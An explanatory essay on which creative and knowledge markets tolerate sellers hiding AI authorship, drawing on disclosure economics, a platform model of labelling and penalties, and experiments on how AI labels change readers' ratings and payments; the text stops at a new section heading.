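# Which Creative and Knowledge Markets Will Tolerate Undisclosed AI Production, and Why

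## What undisclosed AI production is and what counts as tolerating it

Undisclosed AI production means selling work made entirely or mostly by an AI system, such as a picture, song, novel, news article, video game or consultant's report, without telling the buyer. The practice spread after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and let anyone with an internet connection produce fluent text cheaply. Image and music generators have since done the same for pictures and songs. In some markets the practice now draws hardly any complaints, while in others a single discovery has led a publisher to drop an author.

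Suppose a language model wrote an online shop's short, unsigned description of a kettle, and also wrote a memoir of a hard childhood from a few pages of notes. The memoir's jacket shows the author's name and face, and neither seller mentions the AI. A shopper who finds out about the kettle description probably won't mind, as long as the kettle boils as fast as promised. The memoir's reader paid for a person's account of their life in their own words, and may well feel cheated even if every event in it happened.

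A market tolerates undisclosed AI production if the practice is widespread and sellers lose little when it becomes known. If hidden AI work is widespread but nobody has noticed it yet, the market has met only the first condition.

### Editing, assistance and production

In AI production, the software makes most of the work, and the person mainly gives instructions and picks among the results. Much of the work that now involves AI falls short of this. In AI editing, a person writes and the software corrects spelling or trims sentences. In AI assistance, the software also looks up sources, suggests plot turns or drafts occasional passages, but a person still makes most of the work. AI production is open when the seller discloses it. In *AI, Fraud, and Human Creativity*, Metzl describes writing a book of moral principles with OpenAI's GPT-5 and naming the model as co-author because anything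 else would have felt fraudulent.

Buyers and sellers draw these borders in different places. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients who hire freelancers online. Both groups regarded proofreading and condensing as minor uses of AI. Clients uniformly considered generating ideas a major use, whereas many freelancers considered early brainstorming minor. So a freelancer can honestly believe that AI brainstorming needs no disclosure when the client would want to know about it.

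In Counter Craft's *What Memoir Scandals Tell Us about Two LLM Writing Scandals*, the novelist Lincoln Michel offers a rule of thumb: writers should disclose any use of a language model that they would disclose if something else had done the same job. For example, writers don't disclose using a spellchecker, but they are expected to credit borrowed text. The rule works less well for ghostwriting, because publishers often leave a celebrity's ghostwriter off the cover and could by the same logic omit the use of a model. Michel addresses this by adding that writers should disclose any text that comes from a model, which is a stricter standard than publishing applies to people.

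Even the writer may not know whether a work is AI-assisted or AI-produced. The painter Luke Stoffel won a 2026 Benjamin Franklin Award, a prize for independent books, with a memoir written openly with AI. Stoffel's article *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist* (2026) describes the software as a copy editor, brainstorming partner and test reader, which sounds like assistance. Stoffel then ran the article through an AI detector, which scored it as 82% AI-generated.

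### Three reasons for quiet

When nobody in a market complains, there are three possible explanations. Buyers may not care who or what made the work (indifference). They may care but not know (ignorance). Or they may suspect AI was used, dislike it, and keep buying because they see nothing better on offer (resignation).

Indifference and ignorance are easy to confuse, and a small piece of algebra shows why. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, asks when it pays an evaluator, such as an editor or a buyer, to check whether a work reflects real human effort. Let *g* be the reliability of the check, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), let Δ*q* be the value of telling the two kinds of work apart, and let *c* be the cost of checking one item. Checking pays only when

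*g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*, roughly.

If the distinction is worth $100 to an editor and a check costs $20, the check is worth doing only if its reliability is at least about 0.2. Cao uses Δ*q* for differences in quality, but it can also include whatever a buyer would pay for human authorship. The condition for checking can then fail in two ways. For the kettle text, Δ*q* is close to zero, so nobody has a reason to check. For the memoir, Δ*q* may be large, but nobody checks because checks are unreliable (low *g*) or expensive (high *c*). In both cases, an observer sees that the work sells and no one asks whether a person made it.

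The difference shows when AI use is revealed or alleged. Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir*, about a Haitian's journey to Canada, topped the French bestseller list in September 2026, sold about 35,000 copies and drew rave reviews. According to *Ghostwriting or Genius?* (Cordingley, 2026), it won the Fnac novel prize on a Monday. By that Friday the academy that awards the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, had struck it from the shortlist, after an anonymous account on X used the AI detector Pangram to allege that AI had written almost all of it. Orélien denies using AI. The text stayed the same that week, but people's beliefs about its origin changed. In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its 2027 edition over undisclosed AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

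An earlier American case followed a similar course. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Mia Ballard's self-published horror novel *Shy Girl* had thousands of ratings on Goodreads and good early reviews before readers began to say that it looked like AI. Hachette, which was about to publish it in the United States, dropped it in March 2026, a day after The New York Times showed the company its evidence. Ballard denies using AI and blames an acquaintance who edited the manuscript.

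Resignation is harder to document. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Half of the critical reviews of the most suspected title, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, called it AI-written, yet it held 4.1 stars over 4,603 ratings and reviews. Across the sample, suspected books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others, with a median rank of 5.5 against 7.0, a difference well within chance. These results don't establish that buyers do not mind, because Dibia sampled from bestseller lists, which would omit any book that suspicion had already pushed off them. Some of the suspected titles were also guides to a computing certificate, and a candidate with an exam date may have few other options.

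Tolerance survives disclosure only when buyers are indifferent, because learning the truth gives them no reason to act. Buyers who didn't know have a reason to pay less, ask for a refund or avoid the seller. Resigned buyers learn less from an exposure because they already suspected AI use, but with good information about who made what, they can also identify the works people made, which gives them the alternative they lacked.

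Cao's argument suggests, however, that ignorance can sustain itself for years. Once evaluators stop checking, they pay the same for human and machine work, so the people with the highest costs leave. With fewer human works left to find, evaluators have even less reason to check. Anything that suddenly makes checking easy can still end this ignorance, as one anonymous account with a detector did in Paris.

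### Two questions to put to a market

Two measures help predict which kind of quiet a market has. Retained value is the share of a work's worth that buyers still see in it, and would pay for, if the seller tells them AI made it. The exposure penalty is the further loss the seller suffers if buyers find out later that the seller hid AI's role.

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a mathematical model of a platform where creators post content, separates the discount for labeled AI work from the penalty for being caught not disclosing it. A viewer who would value a piece at *v* values it at *f* × *v* if it has an AI label, where *f* is between 0 and 1. If the platform catches a creator who didn't disclose, the viewer values the piece at *k* × *f* × *v*, where *k* is also below 1. For example, if *v* is $10, *f* is 0.8 and *k* is 0.5, the piece is worth $8 with a label and $4 after exposure,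 so the exposure penalty is $4.

The model assumes that *k* is less than 1, so discovery always carries an extra penalty. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* reports experiments consistent with this, in which people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI, and less still when a third party exposed it. But these experiments measured trust, and a reader who distrusts a seller may still buy the next book.

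The two answers can come apart, and the markets where they do are the interesting ones.

For the kettle text, the answer to both questions is no, or close to it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Zhang and Gosline in which people rated AI-made adverts above human ones, but disclosure shrank the advantage. This suggests even commercial copy may lose a little of its appeal when buyers know AI made it.

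For memoir, the answer to both questions is yes, and there is a precedent from before generative AI. James Frey first offered *A Million Little Pieces* to publishers as a novel, and editors turned it down. It then sold as a true story, and according to Michel, that claim to truth was the only reason it sold. When Frey's inventions came to light in the 2000s, the publisher offered readers refunds.

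Freelance clients don't seem to pay less for work made with AI, but they may punish freelancers who hide its use. In the survey by Hwang and colleagues, 81% of clients encouraged AI use in some form, and clients in general wanted freelancers to volunteer the information. Freelancers most commonly disclosed it only when a client asked. A client who encourages AI use but expects disclosure might pay the full rate for work done openly with AI and still drop a freelancer who hid it.

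Cheap genre fiction may be the reverse case. The romance writer known as Coral Hart told the Guardian about writing 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, and advises other authors to keep quiet about using it. Some readers of these novels would surely have paid less had they known. But they can't easily punish the seller, because a reader who avoids one pen name can unknowingly pick up a book under another.

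Michel thinks that Ballard and Frey would probably have avoided trouble had they been open from the start. Stoffel was open from the start, and reports that agents and publishers disappear as soon as they hear how the memoir came about. Stoffel has a book to sell and a grievance, but if the account is right, disclosure removes the penalty for being exposed and leaves the lower price in place, which in Stoffel's case meant that publishers offered nothing.

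### What a buyer can judge, and when

How much buyers care about who made a product depends partly on how well they can judge the product. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that buyers can assess before paying from goods they can assess only in use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. Their example was the removal of an appendix, where the patient has to take the surgeon's word that the organ was diseased.

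A designer can judge whether a stock photograph suits a brochure before paying for a licence, because the whole picture is visible. Readers have to judge a novel by reading it, since the sample chapter may be fine and the ending a mess. Much non-fiction is a credence good, because most buyers will never look up a footnote and rely on the author having done so. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) describes how Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI, appeared in 2026 with citations and source material that a chatbot had made up.

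The designer, then, learns almost nothing about the photograph's quality from finding out that AI made it, and the price should fall only if the designer values human work for its own sake or worries about the legal position. For the non-fiction book, AI authorship bears directly on whether the contents are true. But in all three cases buyers must take on trust the work's provenance, meaning who or what made it and how, since even a reader who has finished a novel can be unable to say who wrote it.

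### Who else can object

Buyers are often the last to find out, and several other parties can end the quiet without them.

Publishers, agents and prize juries have reputations to protect and contracts they can cancel, and they sometimes act before AI use is proven. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's agent reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country* over suspected AI use, but she says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

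Unlike detectors, workers see the work being made. The A.V. Club's *Read This*, citing a Wired feature, reports that bestselling authors have complained anonymously that large publishers force AI tools into editing and that this results in invented quotations. Workers' organisations can also refuse to endorse a compromise. In October 2026 the Society of Authors, the British writers' union, left a charter on ethical AI use less than two weeks after helping to launch it. Members had objected that nobody consulted them, according to Entangled Text's *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026).

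Platforms can set conditions for everyone who sells through them, though so far their rules have been mild. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-made content and, as Cao notes, promises that disclosure will not limit their audience or earnings. Lawmakers can compel disclosure, as the European Union's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act already do in certain cases.

### Why most of the data describe disclosed work

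Undisclosed AI work carries no label to count, so measuring its sales takes unusual resources. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon, none of which told readers whether AI was used. They ran every chapter through the AI detector Pangram and matched the results to daily sales figures that a major publisher had supplied privately. Books with AI text in more than a quarter of their passages made up 20% of the sample and 12.1% of its sales.

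Even this study measures something slightly different from AI production. A novel that a person wrote two-thirds of would fall in its top band. The study also cannot show how disclosure would have affected those sales. Chakrabarty and colleagues think it plausible that nondisclosure helps the sellers, but say they lack the data to show it.

Labelled AI work is a poor guide to how buyers treat undisclosed AI work. Sellers who volunteer a label are likely to be those who expect to lose little by it, which makes buyers look more tolerant than they are. Labelled work also sells at a discount that undisclosed work avoids, so its sales understate what undisclosed work can earn. Scandals make buyers look less tolerant than they are, because the press covers famous novels and ignores anonymous romances. Readers' suspicions are also an unreliable measure of how much work is AI-produced. One reviewer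 in Dibia's sample complained in 2024 that AI had written most of a book published in 2018.

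## When a seller gains by hiding AI use

Economists have a standard argument that sellers can't stay quiet for long. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) reached a similar conclusion.

Suppose five illustrators sell through one website. Buyers who knew how each of them works would pay $100 for the pictures of one who draws everything by hand, and $80, $60, $40 and $20 for the others, each of whom uses more AI than the last. If nobody says anything, buyers can't tell the pictures apart and offer the average, $60. The $100 illustrator then has a reason to prove that the drawings are handmade. The four who remain silent are worth $50 on average, so the $80 illustrator comes forward too, and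 the average falls to $40. The $60 and $40 illustrators follow for the same reason. Only the $20 illustrator stays silent, and buyers can infer from the silence that this illustrator uses the most AI.

If illustrators who use little or no AI prove it, buyers can infer that those who offer no proof rely on it more, even without an admission. Economists call this unravelling. In creative markets, unravelling depends mostly on whether people who work by hand can prove that they do, and whether buyers notice the proof.

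### Why silence lasts anyway

Unravelling requires buyers to know that the seller has information to disclose. Used-car buyers know that every car has a mileage, but someone looking at a picture may never wonder whether AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to attribute unlabelled pictures they like to humans, whether or not a human made them. A seller therefore benefits from saying nothing about a good AI picture. The researchers had removed obvious defects from the AI pictures and did not measure purchases, so the effect may be weaker in actual sales.

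Buyers may not stay this unsuspecting. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. Dibia points out that Amazon's bookshop now contains such a mixture, and buyers who have learned this should be more likely to hold it against a seller who doesn't say whether they used AI.

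Sellers may not know exactly how they used AI. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports research showing that people misremember how they made things with AI help. If some silent sellers have honestly forgotten, buyers have less reason to assume the worst about every seller who stays silent.

The 1981 arguments also assume that buyers can believe what sellers tell them, because sellers can withhold the truth but can't get away with lying. An illustrator who writes "drawn by hand" under a picture proves nothing, since the $20 illustrator can write the same. Buyers can easily believe a seller who admits using AI, because hardly anyone would make that up. But unravelling starts with the sellers who have good news, and buyers can't check a claim that no AI was used. I think this is the premise that fails most badly, and a trusted certificate of human authorship would do more to restore it than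 AI labels would.

Finally, buyers must care whether a seller used AI, and must agree on whether that is good or bad. Shoppers don't mind who wrote the description of a kettle, so no shop gains by proving that a person did. Buyers who do care may disagree. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains how sellers can stay silent when they don't know what their audience prefers. Disclosing AI use might please some of a thriller writer's readers and put off others, so a cautious writer may not disclose it. Crowdfunding audiences seem to be divided in this way, since *How to Disclose?* (2026) concludes that compulsory AI disclosure there can have mixed effects.

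Unravelling is often incomplete in older markets as well. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that makers of healthy foods tend to volunteer nutrition labels while makers of unhealthy ones often don't. Demand shifts when labels become compulsory, which would not happen if shoppers had already inferred that unlabelled foods were likely to be unhealthy.

### What hiding pays

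If buyers don't punish sellers for hiding AI use, someone else has to, or sellers will hide it whenever that is profitable. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, by Juan Wu, Zhe Zhang and Amit Mehra, works out when it is. In their model, viewers assume an unlabelled work is human-made unless the platform exposes it. The platform can rely on its detector alone, or it can also require creators to label AI work and punish those it catches hiding it. Platforms use both approaches. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found four platforms, among them LinkedIn, Pinterest and X, that have no disclosure rule for users but say they detect and label AI content themselves.

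| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | quality of AI work, where human work counts as 1 | 1 |
| *c* | cost of making a work without AI | 0.5 |
| *δ* | cost factor: the share of *c* that AI work costs | 0.2 |
| *β* | detection rate | 0.6 |
| *f* | retained value | differs between sellers |
| *k* | trust factor: the share of the remaining value that survives when the platform catches a seller hiding AI use | 0.8 |
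| *p* | the platform's penalty for hiding | 0, then 0.30 |
| *r* | the platform's commission | 0.3 |

Under a disclosure rule, a seller can earn:

- from human work: (1 − *r*) − *c*
- from disclosed AI work: (1 − *r*) × *f* × *v* − *δ* × *c*
- from hidden AI work: (1 − *r*) × [*β* × (*f* × *k* × *v* − *p*) + (1 − *β*) × *v*] − *δ* × *c*

Human work sells at full value but costs the most to make. Disclosed AI work is cheap to make but always sells at the label discount. Hidden AI work sells for the full *v* if the detector misses it. If the detector catches it, the seller takes both discounts, *f* and *k*, and pays the penalty.

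With the example's numbers, human work earns 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.20. Disclosed AI work earns 0.7*f* − 0.1, and hidden AI work earns 0.336*f* + 0.18 − 0.42*p*. Wu and colleagues use the same values of *r*, *c*, *β* and *k* to draw their charts, as illustrations and not as measurements. Here is what four sellers with different audiences would earn:

| Retained value (*f*) | Human work | Disclosed AI work | Hidden AI work, no penalty | Hidden AI work, penalty 0.30 |
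|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | **0.20** | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 | **0.28** | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | **0.35** | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | **0.53** | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The bold figures mark each seller's best choice when there is no penalty. Sellers work by hand only if *f* is below about 0.06, meaning that their audience would find a known AI work almost worthless. They disclose their AI use if *f* is above about 0.77, and hide it if *f* is in between. Since the model spreads *f* evenly between 0 and 1, 71% of sellers hide their AI use.

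The upper cutoff follows a simple rule. Without a penalty, hiding beats disclosing whenever

*f* < (1 − *β*) / (1 − *β* × *k*).

Here that is 0.4 / 0.52, or 0.77. The commission, the production costs and the quality of the AI work all cancel out, leaving only the chance of discovery and the harm that discovery does to trust. If viewers forgave concealment entirely (*k* = 1), the right-hand side would equal 1, and any seller whose audience discounts AI work at all would rather hide than disclose, even with a very good detector. Better detection matters a great deal when discovery does reduce viewers' trust. With the other numbers unchanged, a detector that caught about 87% of hidden AI work would be enough to end hiding, with no penalty needed.

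With detection at 60%, the platform needs a penalty to stop sellers from hiding AI use. The seller with the most to gain from hiding is at *f* = 0.43, who would earn 0.20 from either human work or disclosed AI work and about 0.32 from hiding. The penalty has to cancel that gain of 0.124. It falls on only 60% of hidden works, and the seller bears 70% of it because the platform's commission shrinks with the revenue, so it must be 0.124 / 0.42, or about 0.30, nearly a third of what a human work is worth to viewers. At this level hiding stops, and the 43% of sellers with the most averse audiences return to human work while the other 57% disclose.

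### Better AI, weaker enforcement

A platform in this model takes a share of revenue and pays none of the production costs, so it has less reason than the seller to favor cheap work that viewers value less. In the example, a disclosure rule raises the platform's income from 0.22 to 0.25 per work, because more creators make their work by hand.

The advantage disappears as AI work improves. With these numbers, the platform prefers a disclosure rule only when *v* is between about 0.43 and 1.30. Below 0.43, AI work is too poor for anyone to bother with. Above 1.30, when an unlabelled AI work draws over 30% more engagement than a human one, the rule mainly drives viewers away from works that would have made the platform money. If the platform kept the rule anyway, its best penalty would rise to about 0.50, stay there until *v* reached about 1.5, and then drop to zero.

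When the platform relies on its detector alone, catching more AI work similarly raises its income only while *v* is below about 1.07. Above that point, every creator uses AI, and catching more of it only makes viewers place a lower value on work they were enjoying. A platform full of excellent AI work would therefore have little commercial reason to pay for a better detector.

Creators as a group always lose from a disclosure rule. In the example, their average profit falls from 0.39 to 0.31. Without the rule, a creator who uses AI gets a label only when the detector catches the work, and suffers no additional loss of trust. The rule forces the creator to either accept the label every time or risk that additional loss. But part of the lost profit came from viewers who would have valued the work less had they known about the AI use. Wu and colleagues do not count effects on viewers, so the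 result is not evidence that disclosure rules do more harm than good.

The prediction fits a video site funded by advertising better than it fits a publisher. Hachette dropped *Shy Girl* even though the book had found readers, presumably because a publisher's name is on everything it sells. A law can also keep a platform enforcing a rule it would otherwise abandon.

### How the model holds up

The assumption that *f* is evenly spread affects how many sellers hide, but not which ones. If every audience in a market retained more than 80% of a work's value, no seller in the example would hide, and if every audience retained close to 50%, all of them would. Wu and colleagues say their results require audiences to differ but don't depend on the even spread.

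The kettle shop's customers hardly care about AI, so *f* is close to 1 and the model predicts that the shop will disclose, which shops rarely do. The prediction fails because the model holds *k* fixed. Shoppers who don't care who wrote a description will hardly punish the shop for not mentioning AI. If *f* and *k* are both 1, hiding and disclosing each earn 0.60, and the nuisance of adding a label is enough to keep the shop from disclosing.

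Each seller in the model also sells a single work, so exposure can't hurt later sales. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, discuss reputations and brand names as private incentives that can keep sellers honest without a court. The seller at *f* = 0.50 gains about 0.10 by hiding instead of disclosing. If exposure also cost this seller the profit on one later work, 0.25, the expected loss at 60% detection would be 0.15, and hiding would no longer pay. A novelist with one well-known name has far more to lose than the profit on one later work, and much more than the romance writer with 21 pen names has.

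There is now field evidence against the assumption that the detection rate stays at 0.6 however sellers behave. In *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery*, Du, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied a digital art platform that first made AI disclosure compulsory and later began detecting and labelling AI works automatically from their metadata, the information software stores in a file. Evasion fell at first under the disclosure rule, but rebounded after automatic detection arrived because creators had learned what the system checked for.

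Du and colleagues also found that unlabelled works then drew more engagement and sales, apparently because buyers had started to take a missing label as a sign of human work. Similarly, experiments on warning labels for disputed content have found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the rest more credible. Wu and colleagues cite a study that found no such boost for unlabelled misinformation, so the effect may not be universal. Where it does occur, partial labelling makes hiding AI use more profitable than the model implies and reverses the 1981 argument. Human artists on the platform presumably gained too.

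Sellers in the model don't mind deceiving people, but some real sellers do, like Metzl, who named GPT-5 as co-author. In the example, a seller whose discomfort was equivalent to losing 0.124 per work would behave exactly as if the platform had imposed the 0.30 penalty. It is hard to say how many sellers feel such discomfort. The early compliance that Du and colleagues observed is weak evidence of conscience, because they attribute it to uncertainty about enforcement.

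The model understates the difficulties human creators face. It assumes that they can clear themselves of a false accusation at no cost, which the cases of Ballard and Mertens contradict, and that they will stay on the platform whatever it does. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compared two Chinese art platforms and found that creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. A platform that gives up on enforcement may lose some of the creators whose work its viewers value most.

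### Expecting a label changes the work

In the model, AI work has the same quality whether or not the seller plans to disclose it. Jussupow and colleagues tested what creators do when they know in advance that their work will be labeled in *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*.

In one study, design students used an AI image generator to make two images on the theme "What Is Beauty?" They were told to assume that viewers of the first image would not learn about the AI and that viewers of the second would. When AI use was to stay hidden, 12 students tried to make the image realistic and 10 tried to remove AI errors. One typed camera settings and lens data into the prompt to make the image look like a photograph. When viewers were going to know, only one student aimed for realism, none worried about errors, and 16 tried to make something imaginative or surreal. Because every student made the hidden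 image first, practice or boredom may explain some of the difference. Still, when students expected AI use to stay hidden, many worked to make the image look human-made, which is another reason to doubt that the detection rate is fixed.

A second experiment avoided the problem of order by assigning 118 designers to conditions at random. The researchers told each designer whether laypeople or experts would judge their image, and whether the panel would be told about the AI. According to Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity* (2026), designers who expected a lay panel to know wrote prompts with 31.9% fewer words and reported 13.9% less effort. Lay judges found the resulting images more novel but less appealing.

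The designers did not expect the label to make their images seem less creative, although the researchers had predicted that the designers would expect this. They did expect the lay panel to underestimate their effort and to rate the image about one point lower, on a seven-point scale, as "an honest work". So they expected no reward for disclosure, and if anything a loss.

A rule that makes disclosed work worse also makes hiding AI use more attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that sellers who plan to disclose put in less effort and their work loses 10% of its quality. If we ignore the effort they save, sellers in the worked example without a penalty would then hide AI use for values of *f* up to about 0.95, instead of 0.77.

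The effect was small and not statistically significant when designers expected expert judges. A disclosure rule may therefore reduce the effort of an illustrator who sells prints to the public but not of one who sells to art directors.

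## How an AI label changes ratings and payments

Wu and colleagues assume a range of retained values in their model, but other researchers have tried to measure how much of its value a work keeps when it is labeled as AI-made. They show the same story, picture or song to two groups, one that believes a person made it and one that believes AI did. The work is identical, so any difference in how the groups respond must come from the label.

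People who believe that AI made a work tend to rate it a little lower, but when they can spend their own money on it, they mostly pay about the same. Pop music is the most likely exception.

### Why a human maker might matter

*Beauty Is Human* reviews several explanations for a human premium, the extra that buyers pay for a work because they know a person made it. One is the effort heuristic, in which people often judge how good a thing is by how much labour seems to have gone into it. Someone who learns that a pencil portrait took 40 hours tends to think better of it than someone who believes it took four, and an image generator takes only seconds.

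Another is authenticity, which here means roughly that a work comes from the person it seems to come from and expresses something of theirs. Memoir depends on this almost entirely, but a love song may also lose something if no one felt the love it describes.

When readers find an odd line in a poem, they assume the poet meant something by it and may enjoy working out what. They have less reason to try if they think nobody meant anything by it.

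Buyers may also care about the maker's income, regardless of the work's quality. Someone can think an AI-made birthday card is perfectly good and still want the £3 to go to an illustrator.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If buyers care about effort, a seller can recover some of the lost value by showing how many hours went into a work made with AI. If they care about authenticity, even a little AI help may lower a work's value, because it makes it less clear whose work it is. If they care about the maker's income, the premium should disappear when they know their money won't reach the maker.

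### Lower marks for the same text

Between March 2023 and June 2024, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran the largest set of label experiments, comprising 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Participants read a poem or a short piece of prose, nearly always written by ChatGPT. Some learned that AI wrote it, while others believed that a person had, usually a participant in an earlier study. The AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. On a seven-point scale, that would lower a story's score from 5 to about 4.7.

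The researchers then tried to eliminate this penalty. They compared poems with prose, first-person with third-person narration, and sad texts with happy ones. They replaced the human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They gave readers articles about how capable AI is, and gave the AI a name, a gender and a portrait. Occasionally a change seemed to work, but the effect didn't replicate. For example, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but the next experiment did not reproduce this. Giving the AI a human identity made the penalty larger once and made no difference in two later attempts.

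To check whether the AI label only let readers admit that they disliked ChatGPT's writing, the researchers had people rate five prizewinning stories from a magazine's 2018 to 2022 short-story competitions. Readers who thought AI had written the stories rated them 0.39 points lower than readers who credited a person.

A third group believed that a person had written the stories with the help of an AI model, and this group also marked them down by 0.39 points. Writers care a great deal about the distinction between AI assistance and AI production, but it made no difference to these readers' ratings. This evidence suggests that a novelist who admits to using AI for a few passages would be marked down as much as one who admits to using it for everything, and so has a strong reason not to disclose it.

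Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reached a somewhat different conclusion about assistance. They pooled studies of how consumers respond to AI in many markets, not just fiction. On average, consumers responded less favorably to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 56% chance that a random rating from someone who thinks a human was responsible will be higher than one from someone who thinks AI was. With no preference, the chance would be 50%.

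The average is a poor guide to any single market, however, because the prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, is very wide. Zehnle and colleagues also found a weaker effect when the AI had limited autonomy, which Raj and colleagues did not find in short fiction. A plausible reason is that buyers who want a result mind less if a machine helps a person produce it, while readers of fiction may care about the person who wrote the story.

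### A discount or a bonus?

A gap between the two groups could mean that people mark AI work down or that they mark human work up. Most of these experiments can't show which, because every participant rates the work with an author in mind.

Zhang and Gosline, whose experiment with adverts came up earlier, think it is a bonus for human work. According to MIT Sloan, they found that people who knew the source of some content favoured human work but showed no aversion to AI work. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, which covers six experiments with 2,965 people, adds that the bonus depends on how the surrounding pictures are labelled. The same picture, labelled as human-made, gained creative value when it was shown among AI-labelled works rather than other human-labelled ones. Pictures presented as joint work by people and AI programs also lost value in these experiments.

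The distinction matters little to an AI seller. If buyers assume that unlabelled work is human, the seller gets the bonus by staying silent and loses it by disclosing. The distinction matters more to a human seller, because a credible human label should become worth more as labelled AI work spreads, at least in buyers' opinion of the work.

### Authenticity, effort and a mind

Raj and colleagues also asked readers about most of the possible explanations for the penalty, and authenticity explained it best. In every experiment where they measured it, readers who saw the AI label found the writing less authentic. Among readers who found a text equally authentic, the label made no significant difference to the other ratings.

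Perceived effort is also a plausible explanation for the lower ratings. In one experiment with 2,753 people, the AI label lowered perceived authenticity by about 0.4 points and perceived effort by about 1.2 points. Among readers who credited a text with the same effort, those who believed that AI wrote it rated it 0.2 to 0.4 points higher.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments themselves. Each reader answered all the questions within a few minutes, so one who disliked a story may have rated it lower on effort, authenticity and enjoyment alike. To show that effort matters, researchers would have to vary only how much effort a work seems to have taken.

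Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Struggle Premium*, asked 70 people, most of them students, which signs of effort they notice in a creative work. Videos of the work in progress came first with 23.1% of the answers, ahead of the time spent (15.6%) and written explanations (15.0%). Mistakes and changes ranked lower, although imperfection is often thought to be a sign of human work. Sultana and colleagues also conclude that signs of effort improve opinions of AI work, but they had no comparison group, so this remains a guess.

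The evidence that people value a mind behind the work comes mainly from music. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes a study by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes, who found this effect even when a person had composed the music. They think that listeners infer from the label that the music lacks meaning, and then imagine less of a story as it plays. The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art, but it's complicated* reports a similar result for pictures. In a two-part study with 150 people in each part, researchers randomly labelled 30 AI images as human or AI work. People could find the AI-labelled images beautiful, but found less meaning in them.

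Authenticity, effort and the presence of a mind have decent support as explanations for the label's effect, but nobody has cleanly separated them, and all three may reflect whether people think a person was really involved. These ratings can't show whether people care about the maker's income, because testing that requires them to pay.

### When the money is real

People can say a story is worth $5 without having to pay that much, so economists use a rule that gives them a reason to answer honestly. Suppose the ending of a story is worth 20 cents to a reader. The reader states the most they would pay, and then a computer draws a price at random. If the reader says 20 cents and the price is 12 cents, the reader pays 12 cents and gets the ending. If the price is 30 cents, the reader pays nothing and doesn't get the ending. A reader who states less than 20 cents may miss a price worth paying,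 and one who states more may overpay.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, used this rule with 654 Americans in December 2024. Everyone read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and then the first part of a story, supposedly typical of his work, about a professor who struggles with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written the story, and half of the readers learned that ChatGPT was the author. The story broke off as the professor began to answer a student's email. Readers then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up for the ending and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out text to get it.

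Readers who knew about ChatGPT's role rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But they would pay only 0.2 cents less for the ending, out of roughly 18 cents, and would work almost exactly as long for it. Reading times were also within about 2% of each other. The two groups' offers had almost the same spread, which suggests that the similar averages don't hide a minority who refuse AI fiction outright. One sign that the groups read differently was that the share who remembered who said a certain line was 6.6 percentage points lower in the AI group.

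These numbers don't quite show that payment was equal. Abel and Johnson report that readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. If the same link held for the label, the 0.28 standard deviation drop in ratings should have cut payment by about 1.3 cents, or 7% of the price. Abel and Johnson can rule out only a payment loss of more than 0.18 standard deviations, which I estimate is between two and three cents. The study could therefore have missed a small penalty in line with the ratings, but not a large one.

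### A market for small games

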